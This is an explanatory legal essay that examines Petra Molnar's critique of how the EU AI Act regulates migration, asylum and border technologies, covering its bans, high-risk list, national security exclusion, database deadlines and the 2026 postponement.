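# Petra Molnar's critique of the EU AI Act's rules on migration and border technology

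## Molnar's case and the law it addresses

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its scope includes software that states use to screen travellers, examine asylum claims and watch their borders. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Toronto, argues that the Act leaves these technologies under-regulated. She was already making this argument in 2022, when the Act was a draft, and repeated it in August 2026, a few weeks after the EU amended the law and postponed much of it.

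Molnar is associate director of York University's Refugee Law Lab. She has worked with migrants since 2008, first as a settlement worker and community organiser and later as a refugee lawyer. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI and Surveillance at the Border* (2024), an interview with the German institute where she was then a fellow, she recalled knowing nothing about algorithms eight years earlier. She turned to the subject through a 2018 report with Lex Gill, a colleague at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the Canadian government was using experimental technology in its immigration system. She combines legal analysis with ethnography, the close study of people in the places where they live. She repeatedly visits places where a technology is in use and talks to migrants, local organisations and journalists. States keep outsiders away from many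 camps and military border zones, so much of her evidence comes from official visits. Her first book, *The Walls Have Eyes*, came out in 2024. Saunders (2025), in *Book Review*, praised her explanation of why the growing faith in technical fixes at borders should cause alarm, though Molnar reports hearing that her work is too qualitative and too driven by stories. Her second book, *Border Necrotechnics* (2026), is an open-access academic study of risk scoring, surveillance towers and biometric identity systems. Fieldwork like hers is good evidence of how border technology affects people, but it cannot settle what the AI Act covers, which depends on the text.

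### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The Council of the EU depicts this as a pyramid with four levels of risk. At the top are the practices prohibited by Article 5, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and scoring people on their social behaviour where the score leads to unjustified treatment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans on AI-generated sexual material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

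High-risk systems come next. Authorities and companies may use them, but only under conditions. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or if its intended use appears on a list at the back of the law. That list, the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, covers eight areas, hiring and schooling among them, and its seventh point deals with migration, asylum and border control. Four uses appear there:

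- polygraphs and similar tools;
- systems that assess whether a person who has entered or intends to enter poses a risk to security or health, or a risk of irregular migration;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of the evidence;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, apart from checks on travel documents.

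The European Commission's guidance page *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of risk assessment, such as software that ranks visa applicants by their likelihood of overstaying, and of detection, such as a surveillance tower that alerts a patrol to people approaching a land border. The list applies only where other EU or national law already allows the use, so it does not itself authorise any use.

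The duties are split between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it and in this field is usually a public authority. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, explain the system to its users, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is suitably accurate and secure. The deployer has to assign people to oversee the system, and a public authority must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

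Under the rules reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. A program that only transcribes an asylum interview can qualify for this exemption, but one that rates the applicant's credibility cannot. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

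The core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For systems already in service by that date, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design first.

The two lower levels matter less for migration. They cover chatbots, which are subject to disclosure duties, and spam filters and video games, which are not. The pyramid excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog traces this exclusion to the final stages of the negotiations. AI in the EU's shared border and police databases has a separate timetable that runs to the end of 2030.

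### The technologies she has in mind

In the June 2022 policy brief *The EU’s AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, Molnar (2022) sorted migration technologies into five groups. She wrote it for a project of the German Marshall Fund and two German foundations, and it remains her most precise statement on the Act.

Predictive analytics in this field means forecasting where groups of people will move or try to cross a border. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had been testing these tools, as well as drones, in the Mediterranean. Molnar told the online magazine Coda Story that software predicts which route a group will take, and commanders use the prediction to decide where to station their forces. The prediction can then help guards carry out a pushback, forcing people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum.

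Her second group is biometrics and emotion recognition, which covers AI that analyses the body, in some versions supposedly to infer feelings or intentions. The example she returns to most often is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot of a lie detector that analysed travellers' facial expressions. Her border enforcement group includes surveillance hardware such as Centaur, a Greek system that monitors refugee camps on the Aegean islands with drones, cameras and perimeter alarms. For the processing of applications, she cited German projects that use voice recognition to check asylum seekers' identities. The last group is data sharing, and a clear example is Eurodac, the EU database of fingerprints and other data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants. She worries that police may obtain data that immigration officials collected.

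Not everything on this list is AI. The brief also mentions metal detectors, thermal cameras and sound cannons (very powerful loudspeakers). Another contributor to Verfassungsblog points out that programs that only follow fixed rules do not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so some software would fall outside it too. A stricter AI Act would therefore still not have covered part of what Molnar documents.

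### The brief of June 2022

Molnar began by praising the proposal, which was the first regional attempt to govern so wide a range of technologies and, in her view, put the EU in a leading position globally. She also welcomed its treatment of migration technologies as high-risk, because this opened a discussion about how to regulate them.

Her complaints were partly about framing. The draft did not sufficiently acknowledge that these technologies create and deepen racial discrimination, it paid no attention to gender, and it was hard for affected communities to understand, which kept them out of the debate. The legal complaint was that it offered no way to ban migration technologies outright, even those she considered a threat to life and liberty. Three demands followed:

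1. Add bans specific to migration to Article 5. These would cover AI that assesses or profiles individuals' risk from personal and sensitive data; AI polygraphs; predictive analytics that serve to intercept people or to curtail and prevent migration; and all remote biometric identification and categorisation in public spaces, borders included. (Remote identification picks a person out at a distance, typically by the face.)
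2. Lengthen the high-risk list. The additions would be other AI-based risk assessments, predictive analytics in migration, asylum and border management, biometric identification systems, and AI for monitoring and surveillance in border control.
3. Amend Article 83 of the draft, so that the Act and its safeguards would cover AI in the EU's large-scale databases.

The proposed bans and the longer high-risk list divide some technologies by purpose. A forecast would have become illegal if it helped a coastguard intercept boats, but high-risk if it helped a ministry plan accommodation. The proposals therefore fell well short of a ban on all border AI. The brief is a little imprecise about the draft, because it describes migration technologies as high-risk without qualification. The request for a longer list makes sense only if the draft's list omitted some of them.

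The database demand uses the draft's article numbering, which has since changed. The digital rights group CDT Europe, in its appeal *International Human Rights Day*, described the draft's treatment of these systems as a carve-out and gave Eurodac as an example. The adopted Act covers them in Article 111, and its Article 83 concerns something else.

Molnar attributed the three demands to a coalition in which she included herself, alongside groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and Privacy International. In her own voice, she named predictive analytics for interceptions, individual risk assessments in refugee and immigration applications, and AI polygraphs, "among others", as candidates for a ban.

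### What she could know, and when

However, Molnar had put her own name to the wider ban on biometric identification a month earlier. *The AI Act* (Molnar and Chander 2022), an opinion article of 17 May 2022 for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, called for the same four bans two weeks before the deadline for amendments. She wrote it with Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi. Its wording differs slightly from the brief's, which matters when quoting them. The article would ban predictive analytics "if used to facilitate pushbacks", a narrower target than preventing migration. It also calls for stronger oversight of data sharing but doesn't mention Article 83. It urges the technology community to move beyond reform towards abolishing harmful technologies, which no amendment to a risk-based law could achieve. For both the article and the brief, Molnar could work from the proposal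 the Commission published in April 2021.

Molnar also gave the Coda Story interview while the Act was being drafted, so she was making a political forecast rather than judging a finished law. She called the Act a unique opportunity for oversight of border technology, provided that certain amendments passed, but said that she and her fellow campaigners did not have high hopes.

The negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023. Molnar responded in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, before the final text was public. She wrote that it was "not yet clear" which border technologies, if any, would count as high-risk, that the exact scope of the bans remained to be seen, and that no migration bans "seem to be" in the Act. She was firmer that the announced ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and education but not the border, and that exemptions for national security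 could cover border enforcement. She also called for a moratorium on the most dangerous border technologies, which was not among the three demands of 2022.

The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024. The harshest criticism that day came from Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of rights groups and researchers with which Molnar had campaigned. In EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024), the coalition argued that the law even enables risky AI in migration and sets up a parallel legal framework for police, migration and security authorities. Molnar's own statements from the period are milder.

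The Act had been in force for six weeks when Molnar discussed it in an interview with the Weizenbaum Institute dated 10 September 2024. She said it lacked "contextual specificity" about border technology and blamed political tensions over migration for the defeat of the coalition's amendments. She cited no article of the law and explained little of the reading behind her verdict. The same is largely true of Molnar (2026), *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders*, an essay of 17 August 2026 in which she wrote that the Act classifies border systems as high-risk "on paper" while carving out law enforcement, national security and migration control. She did not mention the postponement in the Digital Omnibus, which had appeared in the EU's official journal three weeks earlier, although it would have helped her case.

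### The argument in premises

Her statements, taken together, amount to one argument. The arrangement below is a reconstruction from the brief, the articles and the interviews.

1. *AI at borders and in migration decisions threatens basic rights.* Molnar lists life, liberty and security, asylum, privacy, freedom from discrimination, and the right to a fair decision and an appeal. The harm can come about in quite different ways. A faulty risk score may cost someone a fair hearing, whereas surveillance may drive people onto more dangerous routes. Her fieldwork bears mostly on this premise.

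2. *The AI Act neither bans the worst of these uses nor fully covers the rest.* Molnar's usual word here is "carve-outs", and it runs together several complaints: that the Act permits a use, that the high-risk list omits it, that the law excludes it, or that the duties arrive late or out of public view. A use can be open to one complaint and not another. AI polygraphs at borders, for example, escape a specific ban but are on the high-risk list.

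3. *Other law does not fill the gap.* The argument needs this premise, because a practice that the AI Act leaves alone may still be illegal under another statute. Molnar told the Weizenbaum Institute that "very little law" regulates border technology. In the same interview she named refugee law, human rights law and privacy legislation as tools that lawyers have tried to use, so her point must be that these give too weak a grip on who is responsible.

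4. *So border AI is under-governed.* She often uses a stronger word, "unregulated". The premises support only the weaker one, since a technology can carry legal duties and still carry too few.

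## Uses the Act does not ban at borders

Article 5 of the AI Act does not specifically ban any of the three uses that Molnar singled out in 2022: AI polygraphs, individual risk assessments and predictive analytics for interceptions. EU legislators reopened the article in 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, none specific to migration. The Act classifies polygraphs and individual risk assessments as high-risk, but does not list predictive analytics for interceptions at all.

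The European Commission has explained its reading of the borderline cases in two sets of guidelines, neither of which binds a court. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) covers Article 5. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers the high-risk list, and the Commission's Service Desk website gives examples for migration.

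### Emotion recognition and lie detectors

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "emotions" to include intentions, but the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The Act classifies emotion recognition in every other setting as high-risk. Annex III, point 7(a), has a separate high-risk entry for migration, which covers polygraphs and similar tools used by public authorities or on their behalf.

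The European Commission's Service Desk page gives examples close to what Molnar had in mind. In one, a border guard takes a traveller aside at an airport, and software rates their credibility from verbal and non-verbal responses. In another, software gives a consular officer a similar assessment based on a visa applicant's voice. Such a system stays on the list even if a human makes the decision, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Molnar was therefore correct when she claimed in December 2023 that the ban on emotion recognition did not cover borders.

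The European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 would have banned the use of AI to infer emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The final text bans it only in workplaces and education. The Parliament's position also did not go as far as campaigners wanted, since it did not ban migration risk scores or forecasting.

The reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education make it hard to defend leaving borders out. The European Commission says the ban is limited to these settings because of their imbalance of power. It also quotes the Act's scientific concern that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person. Border guards question people from all over the world, and the Commission describes migrants as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on what the authorities decide. Under the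 Act, a border agency generally may not use AI to read its own guards' emotions, but it may use it on the people they question if another law permits it.

The best-known attempt to build a lie detector for borders is the iBorderCtrl pilot, which the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer describes in Verfassungsblog's *EU’s AI Act and Migration Control* (2024). Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard before their journey. Software analysed their non-verbal behaviour, including very small movements, and could score the risk that they were lying. Brouwer cites experts who regard such lie detection as pseudo-science. Molnar has written of lie detectors "used at borders", but Brouwer's two examples, iBorderCtrl and a project called Tresspass, were research projects.

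The German politician Patrick Breyer sued for access to iBorderCtrl's documents after the EU agency that managed its grant withheld many of them. A lower EU court ruled partly in his favour in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling found that the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved justified limiting disclosure. The case was about access to documents, so the courts did not decide whether using a lie detector at a border is lawful. But the outcome makes regulation look weaker as an alternative to a ban, because outsiders could not fully check even a publicly funded test.

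### One lie detector, three people

Suppose a nurse from outside the EU applies for a job at a hospital in Vienna, and the hospital interviews her with software that rates her honesty from her face and voice. The hospital is breaking the law. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, and the ban has applied since February 2025. (If the software read only her written answers it would use no biometric data. It would then escape this ban and count as a high-risk recruitment tool.)

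She gets the job anyway and flies to Vienna, where a border guard runs the same program while interviewing her. Article 5(1)(f) no longer protects her. The program now falls under point 7(a) of Annex III, so the guard may use it as long as other EU or national law allows it. The duties that come with high-risk status start only in December 2027.

If she is fleeing persecution and asks for asylum on arrival, point 7(a) still applies. If officials use the program's rating to judge her account, point 7(c) applies as well, since it covers tools that help to examine asylum claims and the reliability of evidence. Still, no ban protects her, although a wrong reading could now send her back to the people she fled. The job applicant is covered by the strongest rule despite having the least to lose of the three.

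### Scores for individual people

Molnar objects to individual risk profiling because it marks people out before they have done anything. Her example in Coda Story was a system that treats it as a potential red flag when a person goes to a particular mosque every Friday with their family.

The ban closest to these uses is Article 5(1)(d), which covers AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a criminal offence. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

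The ban usually does not cover scores for irregular migration because it applies only to predictions of criminal offences. The European Commission excludes predictions of administrative offences, and overstaying a visa is often only an administrative offence. However, some member states, including Germany, make unauthorised entry a crime, and the Commission notes that an offence's label in national law does not determine whether it is criminal under EU law. A tool that predicted illegal entry solely from someone's age and nationality might therefore fall within the ban. But point 7(b) of Annex III lists systems that assess "a risk of irregular migration", which is good evidence that the legislators meant to allow these scores under conditions.

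Whether the Act bans a system can depend on what the system predicts, as two of the European Commission's examples show. A police system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is presumably illegal. A system that ranks visa applicants by their risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies, is only classed as high-risk, not banned, even though it leads to closer checks on specific groups. The Commission bases the police ban on the principle that authorities should judge people on what they actually do, but the visa system also assesses people for something they have not done.

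Consulates can fairly defend making some predictions, because a short-stay visa depends partly on whether the applicant will leave in time, and an official without software has to guess too. A refused visa is also not a criminal penalty. These arguments are much weaker as a defence of basing the prediction on nationality.

Molnar's mosque example may already be illegal under a different provision. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that leads to worse treatment. The ban applies if that treatment is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Weekly worship is social behaviour over time, it has no obvious connection with a border check, and extra inspections can count as worse treatment. However, the European Commission considers a system that infers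 a traveller's likelihood of irregular migration from recent online searches to be legal unless it amounts to social scoring or a prohibited crime prediction. A court would have to decide how wide the ban is.

The European Commission applies the same ban to refugee camps. In its example, an authority watches a camp with cameras and motion sensors, much as Greece does with Centaur, and uses the data to judge whether particular migrants may abscond. The ban may apply if the data spans a period of time and the other conditions are met. Yet the Commission also considers camp data on people's compliance relevant to decisions about resettlement or employment, and so accepts its use there as long as the procedures in EU migration law ensure fair treatment. That is a generous view of relevance, because somebody's behaviour in a camp may be a poor guide to how they would do in a job.

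Molnar is right that the Act does not ban individual risk profiling in migration. It does list such profiling as high-risk, which was her fallback demand in 2022.

### Forecasting routes

Molnar wrote in Just Security that the AI strategy Frontex published on 9 November 2023 signalled an interest in predictive tools. She worries that forecasts will help guards carry out pushbacks. Asked how relying on a forecast differs from guards using their own brains, she told Coda Story that the technology makes these operations more efficient while the argument about the abuses in them is still unresolved.

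Fathallah (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* that forecasts let authorities begin enforcement before a journey starts, by placing patrols along the expected route. This is plausible, but neither Molnar nor Fathallah identifies a specific pushback that followed from a forecast. The case for a ban therefore rests on the risk and on the record of the agencies that would use the forecasts.

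Several of the Act's provisions come close to covering migration forecasting but do not. The ban on crime prediction applies to predictions about individuals, and the European Commission says it does not cover location-based prediction. One of the Commission's examples is a customs authority that uses known trafficking routes to predict where drugs will be, which is technically close to predicting where migrants will be. Point 7(b) of Annex III covers risks that a "natural person" poses, so the Commission excludes systems that predict migration flows from aggregate data in which nobody is identifiable. Point 7(d) does not cover forecasts either, because it applies to systems that detect people.

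A drone that spots a boat so that a patrol can intercept it is high-risk, but the software used to choose which stretch of sea to watch is not subject to the high-risk duties. A forecast comes under these rules only when someone applies it to individuals, for example by using overstay rates for a route to flag named travellers. The Parliament's 2023 position would have closed this gap by listing the forecasting of migration movements and border crossings as high-risk. The final list is exhaustive and leaves this use out.

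Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog, finds the omission of forecasting questionable. She concedes that analysing trends from public sources looks less intrusive at first glance, but notes that the EU's data protection supervisor warned of high risks to groups as well as individuals when the EU's asylum agency monitored social media. She also criticises Annex III for leaving out phone data extraction and dialect recognition. The Commission's later examples largely address these two points, leaving forecasting as the main gap. Under those examples, software that checks an asylum seeker's route against phone data, or infers a region of origin from speech, is high-risk when officials use the result to examine the claim.

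Fathallah is right that the Act "de-risks" migration forecasting, but overstates the point by including the individual risk assessment of migrants, which is in point 7(b).

A ban may not be the right remedy, because one forecast can serve two purposes. Molnar's 2022 proposal split forecasts by purpose, but even under it an authority could have commissioned a forecast for reception planning and then passed it to the coastguard. Listing forecasting systems as high-risk is easier to defend, because the duties would apply whichever purpose the authority gave.

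A high-risk classification would also be easier to obtain than a ban. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions hold, whereas a new ban needs a full amendment of the Act. Fathallah recommends a "higher-risk classification" for systems that aid pushbacks, and that change could at least begin with a delegated act.

### "No migration tech bans at all"

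Molnar was summarizing in Just Security what seemed to be in the deal. A year later, Brouwer argued in Verfassungsblog that at least four of the Act's general bans may matter for migration control. The two statements are compatible because Molnar was looking for bans written for migration, while Brouwer was looking for any ban that a border authority could break. But Brouwer's four bans vary a good deal in how broadly they apply.

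The ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping has no exception for borders. Authorities may not expand a database of foreigners with faces that AI has scraped from social media. They may still search for a particular person, and the ban does not cover other biometric data such as voice samples.

The ban on biometric categorisation matters most in asylum cases. It covers AI that infers someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, and these are often the grounds on which people claim persecution. An asylum office therefore may not use face analysis to test whether an applicant is gay. The European Commission considers it illegal to deduce race from a voice, but its Service Desk page classifies inferring a region of origin from recorded speech only as high-risk. In practice, region of origin may serve as a proxy for race.

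Brouwer reads the Act's rule on crime prediction as preventing a state from refusing entry on security grounds because of an AI risk assessment, unless the person is already under suspicion. The European Commission takes a more permissive view, under which an assessment can fall outside the ban if it also relies on other elements that are "real, substantial and meaningful". It treats prior suspicion as only the clearest example of such elements.

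The ban on live facial recognition in public is the weakest of the four at the border itself. It applies only to law enforcement, and it has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing persons, preventing serious threats and locating suspects of serious crimes. It also covers only publicly accessible spaces, which do not include border crossing points. According to the European Commission, the street leading to the crossing point and a forest nearby normally count as publicly accessible, as do the common areas of an airport, though not its passport control. Fathallah therefore goes too far in extending the exclusion to "border zones". Facial recognition of travellers at the checkpoint is high-risk under point 7(d).

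The ban on social scoring is a fifth that can apply to migration, given the Commission's example of a camp. Molnar's sentence is accurate about bans specific to migration, but it could mislead readers into thinking that Article 5 does not apply at the border.

### The case for regulating instead

The Commission argues for a high-risk list because rules can make a sensitive system accurate and limit its risks while keeping its benefits. This argument partly applies at borders. Software that detects people at sea can guide a rescue as well as an interception, and a well-tested automated document check may be fairer than one done by a tired official. But migration authorities have exceptions from some of the high-risk duties.

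Article 86 may be the most useful addition for the person concerned. When a decision is based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can ask the authority for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused asylum seeker could learn that a credibility score had counted against her and challenge it on appeal. The Act does not define "clear and meaningful", which leaves authorities some leeway. Verfassungsblog suggests reading the phrase together with the right to an effective remedy and *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on the screening of air passengers. In that case, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to contest them. It also ruled out using self-learning systems to set the risk criteria.

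For risk scores, this is a serious alternative to a ban, because testing can reveal errors in a score and an appeal can correct them. It is much less convincing for lie detectors. Testing and oversight help only if the tool measures something, and the Act itself notes serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. The EU's two data protection bodies had called for a complete ban on lie detectors in this field. A strict regulator might achieve almost the same result by requiring proof of accuracy that no provider could supply, but unlike a ban, that would depend on enforcement.

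The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to listed systems, so it does not cover forecasting tools. Listing them would not be enough, because the right also requires a decision about a particular person, and guards who push a group back across a river do not issue one.

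## National security, EU databases and secrecy

The AI Act allows polygraphs and individual risk scores, but it still covers them. Molnar also uses "carve-outs" for provisions that work differently. Article 2(3) excludes some systems from the Act altogether, so they never have to meet its standards. Article 111 gives older systems extra years before they must comply. Articles 14(5) and 49(4) keep a system under the Act but lift a safeguard or move information out of public view.

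### National security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than on who uses it, so it can cover a police force's system, and an army can lose it by using a system for other purposes.

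Molnar discussed this exclusion in *Petra Molnar, author of ‘The walls have eyes’*, a Computer Weekly interview about her first book. The magazine paraphrased her as saying that, because of the national security carve-outs, the Act's responsibilities "simply do not apply in border spaces". Her quoted words are less sweeping. She said that once a state can call something national security, "the law doesn't apply in the same way", and she asked what good such a law is.

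The paraphrase misstates the Act's text. Annex III's entries on border control, including security risk scores, would be pointless if everything at a border counted as national security. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a system that serves both national security and an ordinary purpose, such as law enforcement or public security. It also covers a military system that an authority later uses for an ordinary purpose, even temporarily.

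The Act does not apply to a surveillance tower in a military zone on the border between Greece and Turkey if the army uses it only to watch for foreign troops. If the tower's software also alerts border police to people crossing on foot, that use is high-risk. An intelligence service's own program to look for terrorists among asylum seekers would probably fall outside the Act.

The legal case for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an EU regulation cannot take it over. This is a good reason to leave out intelligence services but a poor one to leave out border control, which the EU regulates in detail and for which it runs its own databases.

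In *Automating Authority*, a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) describe a longstanding conflict between governments and EU institutions over whether EU law can regulate national security at all. They cite the academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who argues that the Act's national security exclusion contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice, and they expect the question to reach that court.

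Molnar answers the treaty argument on practical grounds, telling Computer Weekly that once a state invokes national security, it owes citizens and researchers even less information about what it is doing. A border agency could then apply the label loosely, and the people with most reason to object would not know enough to do so. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption only if someone outside the agency can check the purpose. This argument is better than the claim that the law stops at the border, but it is still a prediction. The high-risk duties have not started, so no border authority has yet needed Article 2(3) to avoid them, and Molnar gave no example of one relying on it.

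### Applicants abroad and field trials

Two other limits on the Act's scope may affect more migrants than the national security exclusion does. The first is that the Act gives rights to affected people only if they are in the EU, so an asylum seeker in Vienna can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a visa applicant in Dakar cannot. Jones and Lanneau conclude that applicants abroad have none of the protections the Act offers to people inside the EU.

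That goes too far, because the duties of providers and deployers do not depend on where the applicant lives. Once those duties apply, a scoring tool used by a consulate in Dakar must also be suitably accurate and subject to human oversight. But the Act does not give the applicant a right to find out how the tool affected the decision. Jones and Lanneau accept that data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may provide that right.

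The Act also exempts research, development and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Jones and Lanneau, drawing on the Border Violence Monitoring Network, describe EU-funded trials in Greece that included drone flights in the Orestiada region and, in Evros, equipment designed to see through foliage. They ask whether an authority could present such a deployment as research to avoid the rules. A drone flight over a border that people are crossing looks much more like a real-world test, and if it counts as one, the exemption should not apply.

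### Whether the databases use AI

Annex X lists the laws that set up the EU's large-scale IT systems. Besides Eurodac, these include:

- the Schengen Information System (SIS), through which border and police authorities share alerts on people and objects;
- the Visa Information System (VIS);
- the Entry/Exit System (EES), which registers non-EU travellers at the external border;
- the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen visa-exempt travellers before they leave for Europe;
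- a criminal records system for non-EU citizens, and the software that links all these databases.

ETIAS is not running yet. Its official website had given the last quarter of 2026 as the start date, but The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the EU had quietly removed the date and that a launch before 2027 looked very unlikely. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) described the delay in August as indefinite. The European Commission has said only that it will set a date "once all conditions are in place" (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). In mid-October there was still no date and the application portal was closed (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*).

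Once it opens, ETIAS will automatically compare each application with risk indicators for irregular migration, security and public health. Officials in the responsible member state will manually process any application that matches. Brouwer wrote in Verfassungsblog in December 2024 that this process did not yet involve AI, although eu-LISA, the agency that manages the databases, had suggested using machine learning to detect "suspicious requests". Jones and Lanneau, however, call the planned profiling in ETIAS and the VIS perhaps the most invasive use of AI announced so far for these systems.

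The disagreement is about how ETIAS screens travellers. If it only follows fixed rules, it is not AI as the Act defines it, and the Act's deadlines would not affect the millions of travellers it profiles.

SIS and Eurodac, by contrast, have operated for years, but it is harder to establish whether they already use AI. Jones and Lanneau wrote in 2025 that all the Annex X systems are "intended" to use some technology that the Act covers, such as biometric identification, but this describes plans and does not show current use. Brouwer did not count automated border gates as AI either, although they compare a traveller's face with stored images. That exclusion is doubtful because developers generally build modern face-matching software with machine learning. If the matching software behind SIS or Eurodac also uses machine learning, the Act's delay for databases already has a practical effect.

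### The delay for databases

Article 111(1) gives AI components of the Annex X databases until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027. The cut-off applies to the component, so new software added to an old database does not get the extra time. In the meantime, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it evaluates each database or amends the law governing it.

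Article 83 of the draft, which Molnar and her coalition wanted to amend in 2022, would have exempted older database components from the Act indefinitely, unless a change in the databases' own laws significantly altered the components' design or purpose. The adopted text replaced this exemption with a 2030 deadline, which gave the campaign part of what it wanted. The Protect Not Surveil coalition still criticised the delay in its statement of March 2024, but Molnar's own comments on the final Act do not discuss the date.

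The delay does not cover the bans, which already apply. Article 111(1) begins "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). Brouwer overlooks this in Verfassungsblog when she writes that the ban on live facial recognition becomes applicable to police use of the EU databases only by 2031. If police compared live camera images from a public square with faces in SIS today, they would need one of the ban's exceptions. Jones and Lanneau make a similar mistake when they describe "a total exemption from the law until 2030".

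The databases also get less special treatment than the criticism suggests. Article 111(2) gives a grace period to other high-risk systems that are in use before the duties start. A private company's old hiring software never has to comply unless someone significantly changes its design. The grace period for public authorities ends in August 2030, a stricter rule that the Act's recitals justify by public accountability. A database component therefore gets five months more than a national border authority's own software. It also has the advantage that redesigning it does not bring the deadline forward under Article 111(1).

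### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk duties for migration systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. It presents the amendments as a way to ease compliance without lowering the protection of fundamental rights.

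None of these reasons is specific to migration, and the same date applies to hiring and schooling. But the effect on border authorities is larger than a 16-month delay. The grace period under Article 111(2) used to cover only systems in use before 2 August 2026. It now covers those in use before 2 December 2027, and the final deadline is still August 2030. Under the old wording, a ministry that introduced a tool in October 2027 would have had to make it comply from the first day, but now it has almost three years to do so.

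According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council text, the grace period covers a whole "type and model" of system once a single unit is lawfully on the market or in service. If one consulate starts using a program in November 2027, others can install it in 2029 without meeting the new duties until August 2030, as long as the design stays the same. This gives authorities a reason to buy early, and it is probably the most important change in the Digital Omnibus for migrants. Data protection and human rights law still apply.

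### The dates applied to three systems

If eu-LISA added a machine-learning program to ETIAS to flag applicants as likely irregular migrants, that program would be high-risk. So would a separate program, outside the EU databases, that a member state bought to sort visa applications by risk.

| System | In service from | High-risk duties bind from |
|---|---|---|
| ETIAS program | March 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
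| The same ETIAS program | March 2028 | its first day |
| National visa-sorting program | October 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant redesign |

If the ETIAS program wrongly flagged a traveller in 2029, the traveller's protection would therefore depend heavily on when eu-LISA introduced the program. The provider would already have had to check the training data and make human oversight possible if the program launched in 2028, but not if it launched in 2027. The bans apply regardless of the launch date.

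Because ETIAS has been postponed, it may not benefit from the AI Act's delay for EU databases, which covers only AI components on the market or in service before August 2027. A contractor might argue that supplying its software to eu-LISA placed it on the market, even though travellers could not yet apply.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the start of the high-risk duties without changing the database cut-off in Article 111(1). A component that enters service in September 2027 therefore misses that cut-off but still predates the duties. The most natural reading is that it gets the ordinary grace period, to August 2030.

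### The closed part of the register

The Act sets up an EU database in which providers of listed systems, and the public authorities that use them, must register. Most of it will be open to the public, but under Article 49(4), entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can read. These entries are also shorter and, as Jones and Lanneau point out, leave out the data a system uses and its operating logic.

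The recital on the register gives no reason for keeping these entries secret. The usual reason would be that criminals and smugglers could adapt if they knew which tools the authorities had. Jones and Lanneau accept that particular police investigations may need secrecy, but argue that the public should be able to know and debate the methods available to the police. Their distinction is convincing for migration, because a public entry stating that a country scores visa applications by risk would do little to help anyone cheat the system, but lawyers could use it to work out what to ask about.

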